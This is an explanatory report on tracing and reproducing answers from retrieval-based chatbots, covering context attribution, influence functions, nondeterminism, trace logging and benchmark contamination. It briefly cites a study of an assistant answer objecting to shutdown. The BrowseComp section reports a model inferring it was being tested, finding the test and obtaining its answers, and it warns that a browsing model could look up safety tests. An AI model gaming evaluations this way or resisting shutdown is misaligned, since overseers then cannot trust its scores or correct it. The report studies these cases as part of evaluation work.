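$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.67 + 0.02) = 0.345 \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.68 + 0.03) = 0.355$$

and they add up to the full 0.70.

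Shapley values are better for dividing responsibility between the two publishers. But if the publisher of A wants to know whether withdrawing its article would correct the chatbot, leave-one-out is more useful, because it correctly shows that the withdrawal would make almost no difference while B remains.

Shapley values also require a lot of computation. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to retrieved documents and notes that the calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. Ten passages have 1,024 possible combinations, and 98 sentences have more than $10^{29}$.

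ContextCite handles a pair of matching passages better than leave-one-out does, because some of its random deletions remove both. If it were fitted to the raw likelihoods of all four combinations above, without the penalty, its weights would equal the Shapley values. Random deletion helps less as the number of copies grows. With five interchangeable copies, a random deletion removes the other four only one time in 16, so each copy would get a weight of about $0.70/16 \approx 0.04$, compared with a Shapley value of 0.14. A competitor who posted the same accusation on five forums could make each post look almost irrelevant, even though repetition makes models more likely to accept a claim.

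Retrieved pages often overlap in this way. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) added partial and near-duplicate copies of retrieved passages to prompts and found that methods that score one piece at a time fail. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports a similar problem in long visual documents, where hiding one region can leave the answer unchanged because the same fact appears elsewhere. The practical remedy is to group the passages that state the same fact and delete them together, which gives a score of 0.70 in the example. Someone still has to identify which passages belong together, and paraphrases make that harder.

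### Telling the context from memory

In the table above, 0.20 is the likelihood that the model would give the answer without either passage. If the model had already learned about the fine in training, that figure might be 0.85. Deleting both passages would then change the likelihood little, so both would get low scores even though they state the claim and the model read them.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three open-weight models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, so that the models would already know some of the material they were later given. They then asked questions with six passages in the context, three from those documents and three from documents that the models had not seen in this training. They tried to tell the two kinds of passage apart using the scores of four attribution methods, including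 ContextCite. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The passages' rankings also changed considerably once a model had learned some of the material.

None of the four methods was designed to separate the two kinds, and the researchers had to add their own rule for turning scores into labels. The result is still a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a page played no part. Abbas and colleagues likewise found leave-one-out a weak detector of claims from memory, with scores of 0.54 to 0.67. A large drop when a page is removed is good evidence that the page affected the answer, but a small drop may mean that the page was irrelevant, that another page said the same thing, or that the model had already learned it in training.

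Another approach is to examine the model's internal states. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise whether an answer came from memory or from the context. When the researchers paired facts that a model knew with unrelated passages, the probes attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When memory and context were each enough to answer the question, the probes attributed 87.1% to the context. If the probes are right, this suggests that models usually rely on the context even when they could answer from memory. But the probes were less accurate when an unrelated passage happened to contain the exact words of the answer, so they may partly be detecting matching words.

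### Tracing an answer into the training data

The influence of a training document is, in principle, the difference between the model and one trained without that document. It can be measured directly only on a tiny scale. *LoRIF* (2026) measured it for 50 of 1,024 training examples, and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds because training involves chance. Each seed required one model trained on all the examples and 50 models each missing a different example, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

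Influence functions estimate the difference without retraining. For a training document $z$, the formula is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the statement about the fine, and $L(z,\theta)$ is the model's error in predicting the document $z$. The last factor gives the direction in which training on $z$ moves the weights. The matrix $H$ describes how much a change in each direction would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the training data. The first factor describes how much a change in the weights alters $f$. A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would make the statement more likely.

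$H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a large model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They examined an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the crew of a spaceship prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind.

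The influence on a typical answer was spread over many texts, so it may not be possible to trace what the model learned to just a few documents. The researchers acknowledge that they could search only a fraction of the training data, used only some of the model's weights, and did not cover the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also acknowledge that their formula describes small changes around the finished model, which can differ from the result of retraining.

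More recent methods follow the training process itself. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated how each training example affects the result through every step of training. To test this, they removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and retrained it with the same random choices. The predicted and actual results had a correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. However, each prediction requires its own pass back through the whole training run, which takes about as much computation as training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced this computation by measuring combinations of predictions in each pass, and tested the method on a language model with 92 million parameters.

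Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, made accurate predictions for a small image classifier, with a correlation of 0.96, but it can fail over the full training run of a language model. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an 86-million-parameter model that learned arithmetic over 30,518 training steps. The numbers in the calculation grew until 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting their growth prevented this, but the scores then had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. MAGIC worked over short stretches of training, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 over 100 steps in a larger model.

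Even these accurate scores applied to only one training run. With a different random seed, the ranking of individual blocks of text was almost unrelated to the first, but the patterns for whole kinds of text stayed the same. For example, deleting all the worked examples cut the larger model's score from 148 correct answers out of 200 to none. Claims about kinds of training data are therefore easier to establish than claims about one document. This is little help to a roofer who wants to know whether one newspaper article is to blame.

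Repeated text also makes influence hard to measure. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) notes that if two copyright owners have nearly identical works in the training data, each work gets a leave-one-out score close to zero, so a royalty scheme based on those scores would pay neither owner. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) warns that methods which add up the influence of separate examples may fail when many closely related examples are removed. Gunn also says that no existing scheme can predict the effect of deleting training data to any desired accuracy for real AI systems. He proposes one that could, under a smoothness assumption that he has checked only on a very small model. Making its error ten times smaller would take roughly a hundred times as much computation and storage.

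### Searching the training data for matching text

An approach that needs less computation is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The tool finds the longest word sequences in an answer that also occur in the training data, keeps the rarest, and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds because the researchers sorted the data in advance, which lets the tool look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

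A match shows that the model could have learned those words from that document, but not that the document affected the answer. The researchers warn users not to treat the results as causes or as supporting evidence. The tool can also miss a source that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness with code. OLMoTrace was good at finding the source of very short fragments, but it did much worse than a competing method on fragments longer than 15 tokens when names in the code had changed.

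The greatest limitation is access. OLMoTrace can work with any model, but whoever runs it needs the complete training data, which most developers keep private. Influence functions require both the training data and the model's weights. The homeowner and the roofing firm therefore can't use either method on most commercial chatbots, although the developer could.

### What happened before the model read the pages

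All these methods take the context as given. They can't explain why it contained those pages and not others.

A list of retrieved pages doesn't establish what the model read. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a standard format for records that link each claim in an answer to its evidence. When Ozturk and Aydiner tested their own company's system, they found that in 118 of 221 cases, the software had removed the text containing the answer before the model received it. A retrieval log would still have listed the right document. The researchers chose the cases, so this is not a general failure rate, but it is a good reason to record the text as the model received it.

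The search query is the easiest of the earlier steps to examine, because a browsing model writes the query itself. An operator can treat the query as the output and apply leave-one-out or ContextCite to the context the model had when it wrote the query. If deleting a forum post makes the query "Marrow Lane Roofing fraud" much less likely, the post helped to prompt the search. The operator needs a trace that includes the model's context at every step to do this.

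The ranking of the results is harder to explain because it depends on a search engine that often belongs to another company. The operator can shuffle the results to test whether their order changes the answer, but only the search company can find out why the forum post came first.

Pages that the model never opened get no score, because their text was not in the context to delete. Suppose the seventh result was an unopened report that the court had cleared the firm. The operator can add its text to the context and rerun the model, and the answer may change to the opposite. But the operator has to think to try that page, and the most important page may not have been among the results.

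Long browsing runs add another problem, because an early page can matter mainly through the searches that it prompts. Suppose the model reads a forum post $z_1$, searches for "fraud" because of it, and finds the pages $D_2(z_1)$, which repeat the accusation. Let $f$ be the probability that the final answer accuses the firm. Deleting the post from the final context measures its direct effect:

$$f(z_1, D_2(z_1)) - f(\varnothing, D_2(z_1))$$

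The total effect also allows for the different pages $D_2(\varnothing)$ that the model would have found without the post:

$$f(z_1, D_2(z_1)) - f(\varnothing, D_2(\varnothing))$$

With invented figures, the direct effect might be $0.90 - 0.88 = 0.02$ and the total effect $0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60$. Leave-one-out on the final context would measure only the direct effect, so the page would appear to have had little influence even though it shaped the rest of the investigation.

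To measure the total effect, the operator has to restart the run just before the model read the post. The model then writes new queries and a new answer, so the operator must repeat the run many times, with and without the post, and count the accusations. Reliably distinguishing a 90% rate from an 80% rate takes about 200 runs with the post and 200 without it. If the original run opened 50 pages, testing every page this way would take more than 10,000 runs. The comparison also fails if the search results or pages have changed and nobody kept copies.

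### Easier or harder than with a closed-book model

Retrieval makes it much easier to show that a particular text influenced an answer. The operator can delete or change a page and see whether the answer changes, and an outsider who has the pages can paste them into the same model and compare its answers. With a closed-book model, outsiders usually have no access to the training data, and even the developer cannot reliably measure the effect of one document on a large model.

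Retrieval makes a complete explanation harder, however. A closed-book answer depends on the weights and the prompt, which stay the same while someone investigates. A retrieving system's answer still depends on weights whose contents are hard to trace, and also on queries, rankings and choices of pages that interact with one another. This adds little difficulty when the system searched once and read five pages, since an operator could test all 32 combinations of them. After a long browsing run, an operator can realistically test only a few suspected pages.

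On balance, retrieval helps accountability, because most complaints concern one statement and do not require a complete explanation. If the chatbot wrongly reports a fine, the operator can first delete every retrieved passage that mentions it and run the query again. If the claim disappears, the operator can look for the passage responsible and the search that found it. If the claim remains, the model can produce it without those passages, so correcting the source pages will not be enough.

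## Repeating an answer and keeping a record of it

Suppose the chatbot told the homeowner on Monday that a court had fined Marrow Lane Roofing. The firm complains, and on Thursday the operator asks the same question three times, but none of the answers mentions a fine. These answers don't show what the system read on Monday, and they are only weak evidence that the accusation is rare. If the accusation appears in an answer with probability $p$, the chance that three independent runs all leave it out is $(1-p)^3$. With $p = 0.63$ that chance is about 5%, so the operator can't rule out that the accusation appears in more than half of the system's answers.

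*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) gives this calculation for firms that check whether AI search products cite them. The researchers run a company that sells such measurements, but the arithmetic applies to anyone who draws a conclusion from asking a chatbot a few times.

### Why the second answer differs

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the program usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The draws come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. An engineer who repeats the seed, the model, the context and the arithmetic will get the same text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) provides code that does this with two copies of GPT-2, a small, old model.

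A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely one. Commercial servers can still give different answers to the same prompt at that setting, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the answer depends slightly on how busy the server is.

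Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by an AI company, measured the effect. A large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds instead of 26. An operator that runs its own model could accept the slower speed, but a chatbot's user cannot choose the software that runs the model.

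The model may also have changed since Monday. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update weights, safety policies and servers without changing the address that customers' software calls. Using a dated model name doesn't rule this out, because the configuration behind an unchanged name can drift (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026). Existing tests are good at telling models apart, and one distinguishes 42 versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But such tests typically miss changes in how the provider runs the same model. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that this affects accountability, because a published safety evaluation may describe a different system from the one customers are using.

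A closed-book model has all of these problems, and retrieval adds more. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes an open deep research model, reports that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query repeated within a short interval, and that the results diverged further after a week. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), switching between a phone and a desktop computer changed the sources in Google's AI Overviews much more than switching between Texas and New Jersey did. Small changes of wording, such as "what's" for "what is", also changed the sources. Pages can also change or disappear between runs.

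### How much varies within minutes

Researchers usually measure repeatability as the number of sources that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either one. Two runs with ten sources each and five in common score $5/15 \approx 0.33$.

The table gives average overlaps for repeated questions. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode with Swiss consumer questions, and its ranges cover four subject areas.

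| Study | Product | Time between runs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | Google Search | None | 0.78 |
| | AI Overviews | None | 0.66 |
| | Gemini | None | 0.46 |
| Mehri and colleagues | ChatGPT | Same occasion | 0.30 |
| | ChatGPT | Different days | 0.28 |
| Schulte and colleagues | Four products | Up to 24 hours | 0.32–0.43 |
| | Four products | Consecutive days | 0.34–0.42 |

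Ordinary search also varies, but less than the AI products built on it. For those products, repeating a question a few days later produced little more variation than repeating it the same day. Mehri and colleagues attribute 66% of the variance in which websites ChatGPT cited to repeats on the same occasion, and less than 4% to the day and time.

Longer delays probably matter more. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months and found 45% overlap for ordinary Google results but only 18% for AI Overviews. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of changes to the web, the search engine and the model from the variation that would have occurred anyway.

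The figures are a poor basis for ranking products. Schulte and colleagues found Gemini the most consistent of the four products they compared, with an overlap of 0.51, while Perplexity had 0.28. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found about 0.30 for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity. The choice of questions and the method of collecting answers evidently affect the results a great deal.

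When the sources change, the answer sometimes changes too. *Characterizing Web Search* also tested five AI search systems on questions with a yes, no or mixed answer, repeating each question five minutes later. Between 9% and 27% of the verdicts changed, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. For example, Google's AI Overview first said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said five minutes later that it does. A language model sorted the answers into the three categories, so some of the changes may be sorting errors.

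### The Reddit Answers audit

An audit from September 2026 traced the variation to one stage of the process. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, a feature that searches Reddit and writes an answer from its users' posts and comments. They collected requests for advice from 20 Reddit communities on subjects such as money, health, law and parenting. They used a language model to shorten these into 10,000 search questions, because the feature rejects long ones, and put each question to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart.

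Half of the communities were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and half were smaller, with a median of 210,000.

| | Large communities | Small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Median overlap in retrieved posts | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Pairs of runs that retrieved exactly the same posts | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with the same posts in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Nearly identical answers when the posts were the same | 89.6% | 74.8% |
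| Nearly identical answers when the posts differed | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The median of 0.60 is misleading on its own because most pairs of runs either matched exactly or differed widely. Among non-matching pairs from large communities, the median overlap was only 0.26.

The last two rows indicate that almost all the variation comes from retrieval. When the feature found the same posts, it nearly always wrote the same answer, but when it found different posts in the large communities, the answers matched in only one of 8,657 pairs. *TaxoBench* (2026) found a similar contrast in research agents, whose scores hardly varied between runs when the researchers supplied the documents but varied more when the agents had to search for them.

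Stored answers could also explain part of the Reddit result. If the feature sometimes saved a whole answer and served it again, the posts and the text would match even though the model had written the answer only once. Goyal and colleagues say the feature answers each question afresh, but an outsider can't easily check this. Stored answers would not explain why the posts differed in the remaining pairs, so retrieval would still be unstable.

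The threshold for "nearly identical" was also very high, and answers drawn from different posts often had similar content. Repeated answers had a median similarity of 0.91 for the large communities, compared with 0.33 for unrelated questions from the same community. A user who wants general advice on choosing a roofer may therefore notice little difference, but the answer to a question about one local firm depends more on whether the search finds a particular post. Small communities, where people are most likely to discuss such a firm, gave the least repeatable results.

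Repetition did reveal stable preferences. Within the discussions it retrieved, Reddit Answers favoured comments that other users had already voted up. The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Selected comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, and the others after 5.9 hours. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the total but only 0.5% of those selected.

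The feature was also more likely to use formal, directive comments than accounts of personal experience, even after the researchers allowed for votes and position. It then rewrote most of the remaining personal accounts in impersonal language. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments and 0.06% of the answers. If one angry customer's early comment about Marrow Lane Roofing attracted votes, it could reach the homeowner as general advice to avoid the firm.

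These are correlations, since the researchers couldn't change a comment's votes and try again. The audit also covers only requests for advice, made to one product that searches one site. It is good evidence that retrieval can be the main source of variation, but the figure of 0.60 is weak evidence about a browsing model on the open web.

### How differences build up over a long run

A browsing model has more chances to diverge because each step depends on the ones before. Suppose a run has ten steps, such as choosing a query or opening a page, and each repeats with probability 0.9 if everything before it has repeated. The probability that the whole run repeats is

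$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

With 50 steps it is about 0.5%. These figures are invented, and real steps are not equally reliable, but early differences seem to be common. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason and colleagues in which repeated runs of coding agents diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs and found that scores varied at least as much at zero as at a higher temperature.

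Two runs that take different steps can still reach the same conclusion, so the answer may be more repeatable than the steps. That is reassuring for the homeowner, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know the steps. With ten steps, seven repeats would give a 95% chance of reproducing Monday's run at least once, if the model, the search engine and the web had stayed the same. But without a record of Monday's run, the investigator could not tell which repeat, if any, matched it.

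### What a trace needs to contain

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole run, because the final answer often doesn't show where the variation began. For a system that retrieves sources, a sufficient trace would contain the items in this table.

| Item | What an investigator can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and server configuration | Whether an update changed the system's behaviour |
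| System instructions, conversation and saved notes | Whether the developer's rules, the user's wording or an outdated note led to the error |
| Settings, such as search mode, language, location and temperature | Whether another user would have received different results |
| Search queries, or the decision not to search | Whether the model relied on memory or looked for only one side of the story |
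| Ranked results, including unopened ones | Whether the search engine missed the right page or the model ignored it |
| Page text as the model received it, with a time and a hash | Whether the page contained the error or a hidden instruction, or the software cut out a correction |
| Intermediate steps, including retries and blocked actions | Which step first went wrong |
| Final answer and citations | Whether the model misreported what it had read |

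A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing one character of the text almost certainly changes the code. If the newspaper later produces an old version of its report, the investigator can use the hash to check whether the model received exactly that text. But nobody can rebuild a lost page from its hash. The hash also doesn't prove that the operator's record is unaltered, because the operator could change the text and calculate a new hash. To prevent that, the operator would have to give the original hash to someone else when the model received the text.

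The record should also state what is missing. Ozturk and Aydiner propose that when a system can't produce a value, it should record that the value is absent and why, never a zero or a default. Otherwise an empty list of results could mean either that the search found nothing or that the logging software failed. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), the data for 4 and 5 June were exact duplicates, so they may have come from one measurement rather than two. A note of whether each answer came from a stored copy would have shown which.

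Ozturk and Aydiner distinguish a repeatable record from repeatable generation. Two people can check the same stored record and agree on what it contains, even if the model would never write that answer again. The record can be complete and unaltered even if the answer in it is wrong. Intermediate reasoning also needs caution because a model's written reason for opening a page may not be the real cause. To investigate the real cause, someone would have to use the stored text for context attribution or rerun the model from that step.

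### Who has the record today

The homeowner normally has the answer and its links, though some answers have no links. In repeated tests by Schulte and colleagues, only 42% of ChatGPT's answers included a source that the researchers could extract. Some products also display their searches, which is how users discovered that Grok was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. A downloaded copy of the conversation is useful evidence of what the chatbot said, but it is a full trace only if it includes the queries, the results and the text of the pages.

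The provider can log much more, although the record may be split between companies. The chatbot's operator may hold the conversation, the model developer may hold the server configuration, and the search company may hold the reasons for the ranking. How long each log is kept depends on the company's terms, the type of account and any legal duty to retain it. A user who intends to complain should therefore save the answer and copies of the linked pages immediately, note the time, and ask the provider to preserve its log.

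Outsiders have the least access to the information needed to repeat or record an answer. Mehri and colleagues explain that Google's AI features may run several related searches for one question, and that nobody outside the company can see those searches. Reddit offers researchers no official way to collect its AI answers, so Goyal and colleagues had to capture the data that the site sent to a web browser.

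Marrow Lane Roofing is in a worse position than the homeowner or a researcher. It took no part in the conversation and may learn of the accusation only if a customer mentions it. It can ask the chatbot about itself every day, but it can't get a record of the run that lost it the job.

### Reasons not to keep everything

A full trace can reveal more about a person than the answer does. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and an assistant with access to email may copy private messages into its context. Anyone who steals the trace or obtains it through a court gets all of this. Interests can also conflict, as when the homeowner wants to delete a conversation that the roofing firm needs as evidence.

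Storage is a smaller obstacle. Suppose a run reads 50 pages with 20 kilobytes of text each, or about one megabyte. A service with 100 million such runs a day would add 100 terabytes of text daily. But many runs read the same pages, so the operator could store each version of a page once and refer to it by its hash. This would save much less space for private documents, which few runs share.

Copying the pages raises a copyright question even if nobody republishes them. A publisher that has tried to keep AI companies off its site may object to a permanent archive of its articles. Keeping only each page's address and hash would avoid most of the copying, but the record would then be useful as evidence only if someone else had kept the page.

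Companies also have commercial reasons to keep traces secret. System instructions, ranking methods and intermediate reasoning could help a competitor imitate the product, and details of the safety filters could help an attacker get past them. These are good reasons not to publish traces but weaker reasons not to keep them, because an independent examiner could inspect a trace in confidence and report only what caused the error.

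A reasonable compromise would be to keep full traces for a limited period, restrict access to them, and suspend deletion when someone complains. The period has to be long enough for people to discover the harm. If the operator deletes traces after 30 days and the roofer learns in the third month why customers stopped calling, the complaint will come too late to preserve them. Keeping the queries, addresses and hashes for longer than the full text would preserve some evidence, though the queries can be as private as the conversation.

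## Testing a system whose sources keep changing

A trace helps explain an answer a system has already given. Developers and regulators also want to know how the system will behave in future, so they test it on a sample of questions and assume that its later answers will resemble its test answers.

For a closed-book model, this assumption is usually reasonable. Let $g(x, y)$ be 1 if $y$ is an acceptable answer to question $x$, and 0 otherwise. A test estimates the average

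$$A = \mathbb{E}\,[\,g(x, y)\,], \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x)$$

over questions of a certain kind. The formula contains no date, so the estimate holds for as long as the developer leaves the weights, instructions and server software alone (though a right answer can become wrong when the facts change). Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions about local firms and gets no false accusations. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is lower.

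For a retrieving system, the average depends on the time $t$ of the test:

$$A(t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,g(x, y)\,], \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, D), \qquad D = R(x, w_t, s, u)$$

A test run on Monday covers the web as it was that day, one search engine and one set of user settings. If a competitor posts accusations against Marrow Lane Roofing on Tuesday, a system that passed Monday's test could still repeat them to customers on Wednesday.

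If everything except the sources stays fixed, the score can move only through questions whose available sources have changed. If these make up a share $q$ of the test, then

$$|A(t_1) - A(t_0)| \le q$$

Suppose a company's chatbot searches only its own manuals, and edits since the test affect 2% of the test questions. The score can have changed by at most two percentage points, and the company can measure the change by repeating only those questions. On the open web, new pages could affect almost any question, so the affected share may be close to 100%, which would make the limit useless. The average can also stay steady despite a serious change, because a false accusation against one firm would hardly affect a score across 1,000 firms.

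### When the answers are online

A browsing model can also retrieve material derived from a test while taking it, sometimes including the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three search agents from Perplexity on three well-known tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions.

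When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. These questions make up 3.4% of the test, so if the drop is in percentage points, it lowers the whole score by about $0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.5$ points. This is small, but so are the gaps between leading models on some tests. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the problem depends on the search tool as well as the test.

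In their 2026 study of medical questions, Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face and distinguished three levels of contamination. At the mildest level, the search results include web addresses that point to the test, for example by containing its name. At the next, the model opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage but not the answer. At the most serious, the page contains both the question and the answer.

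The table shows how often Tongyi DeepResearch found an explicit answer in each of the six sets of questions, calculated from the study's counts.

| Question set | Questions | Answer found online | Correct when answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 95% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 98% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 100% |
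| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 89% |

According to the study's introduction, accuracy was above 95% once the model had found the answer, however hard the test. That is roughly right overall, but not for MedXpertQA or Medbullets. The last three rows are also based on only 23, 3 and 9 questions.

The study also reports that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the model scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on those for which no address pointing to a test appeared in its results. It found explicit answers to only three of the 149, so copied answers can explain at most two points of the gap. The questions with such addresses may also have been easier. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the model scored higher on the questions without such addresses than on the full set.

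Changes in the model's answer to the same question are better evidence. On MedMCQA, the model's provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it found the explicit answer and 79% of the time one step later. The researchers counted a missing provisional answer as wrong, which exaggerates the jump, but a jump this large must be partly real. Excluding every question for which the model found an explicit answer would lower its MedMCQA score from 87% to about 85%.

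Finding a leaked answer does not always raise a model's score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it had little to gain. Leakage also depends on which sources a model uses. Valyu, a research agent that seems to favour curated sources, found no leaked answers on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test written from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research.

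Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that testers should record search-time contamination for each run. The publisher of a test can't certify that it is free of this contamination, because contamination depends on which model is tested, which search tool it uses, and what day the test is run.

### A model that identified its test

BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic ran it on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with several copies of the model working together. In March, an improved check showed that the model had used material from the test itself to answer 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the pages this material came from and reran the 11 questions. The model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

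According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Claude Opus 4.6 twice inferred from a question's odd specificity that it was being tested, then identified the test and obtained the answers. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. In four cases, the model looked for the test instead of researching the question and gave no usable answer, so this behaviour can lower a score as well as raise it.

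Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That seems fair, and the effect on the score was tiny. The two cases matter more for what they imply about safety tests. A closed-book model may suspect that a strange request is a test, but only a browsing model could look the request up, find the published test and read what its scorers count as good behaviour. The BrowseComp cases don't show that any model has done this in a safety test, but they give testers reason to check for it.

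### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is a blocklist, which stops the model from opening pages known to contain the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combined a blocklist with a second model that read every transcript and flagged suspected cases. Staff checked these and marked the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. A later version of the check found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

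Blocklists miss copies that nobody knows about. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the benefit of search, and some of the remaining benefit may have come from copies on other sites. Blocking a whole site also removes legitimate pages, so the test uses a different web from the one users have.

Some testers limit the search by date instead, especially when they ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that, despite the date filter, at least one page revealed important later information for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. A page gave away the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

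They measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% earns 0.25. An OpenAI open-weight model scored 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with clean ones, so almost all of its apparent forecasting skill came from the leaks.

A frozen collection of pages gives the tester much more control. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for BrowseComp with 100,195 documents. Some contain the necessary evidence and others are plausible distractions. Every model can search the same pages, and later researchers can repeat the test. Testers can also measure the search tool's effect separately from the model's. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with a simple keyword search and 70.1% with a better search tool.

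Building the collection took 14 student annotators more than 400 hours, and only 830 of the 1,266 questions were kept. The researchers dropped questions when OpenAI's o3 model supplied no usable evidence, when they could not download a page it had cited, or when the annotators could not complete the evidence. The remaining questions may therefore suit current search methods better than the original set did.

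A frozen collection also gets older while models learn more. In *LiveBrowseComp*, one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly from memory in at least one of four attempts. A high score on such a test may reflect what the model already knew as much as its ability to search.

Testing with questions about recent facts reduces this problem. *LiveBrowseComp* uses questions about facts from the previous 90 days, and models scored about 25 to 40 points lower on it than on BrowseComp. People needed similar effort for both tests, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. Models' rankings on BrowseComp also did not reliably predict their rankings on LiveBrowseComp.

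The test takes constant work because its questions stop being fresh within months. Three people had to try and fail to solve each question within 30 minutes, and other reviewers checked the evidence. The makers also excluded facts that might change during the 90 days, such as league standings, because each question needed one stable answer. The test therefore measures whether a model can find recent facts, but not whether it notices that a fact has changed since a page was written.

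A private test prevents models from finding a copy of the questions online, but it doesn't remove every source of contamination. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. A model may have learned those reports in training, and a browsing model could also retrieve them. A browsing model usually has to send parts of each question to a search engine, often one owned by another company, so the questions don't stay entirely private. Outsiders also can't check whether the questions are fair or the marking is correct.

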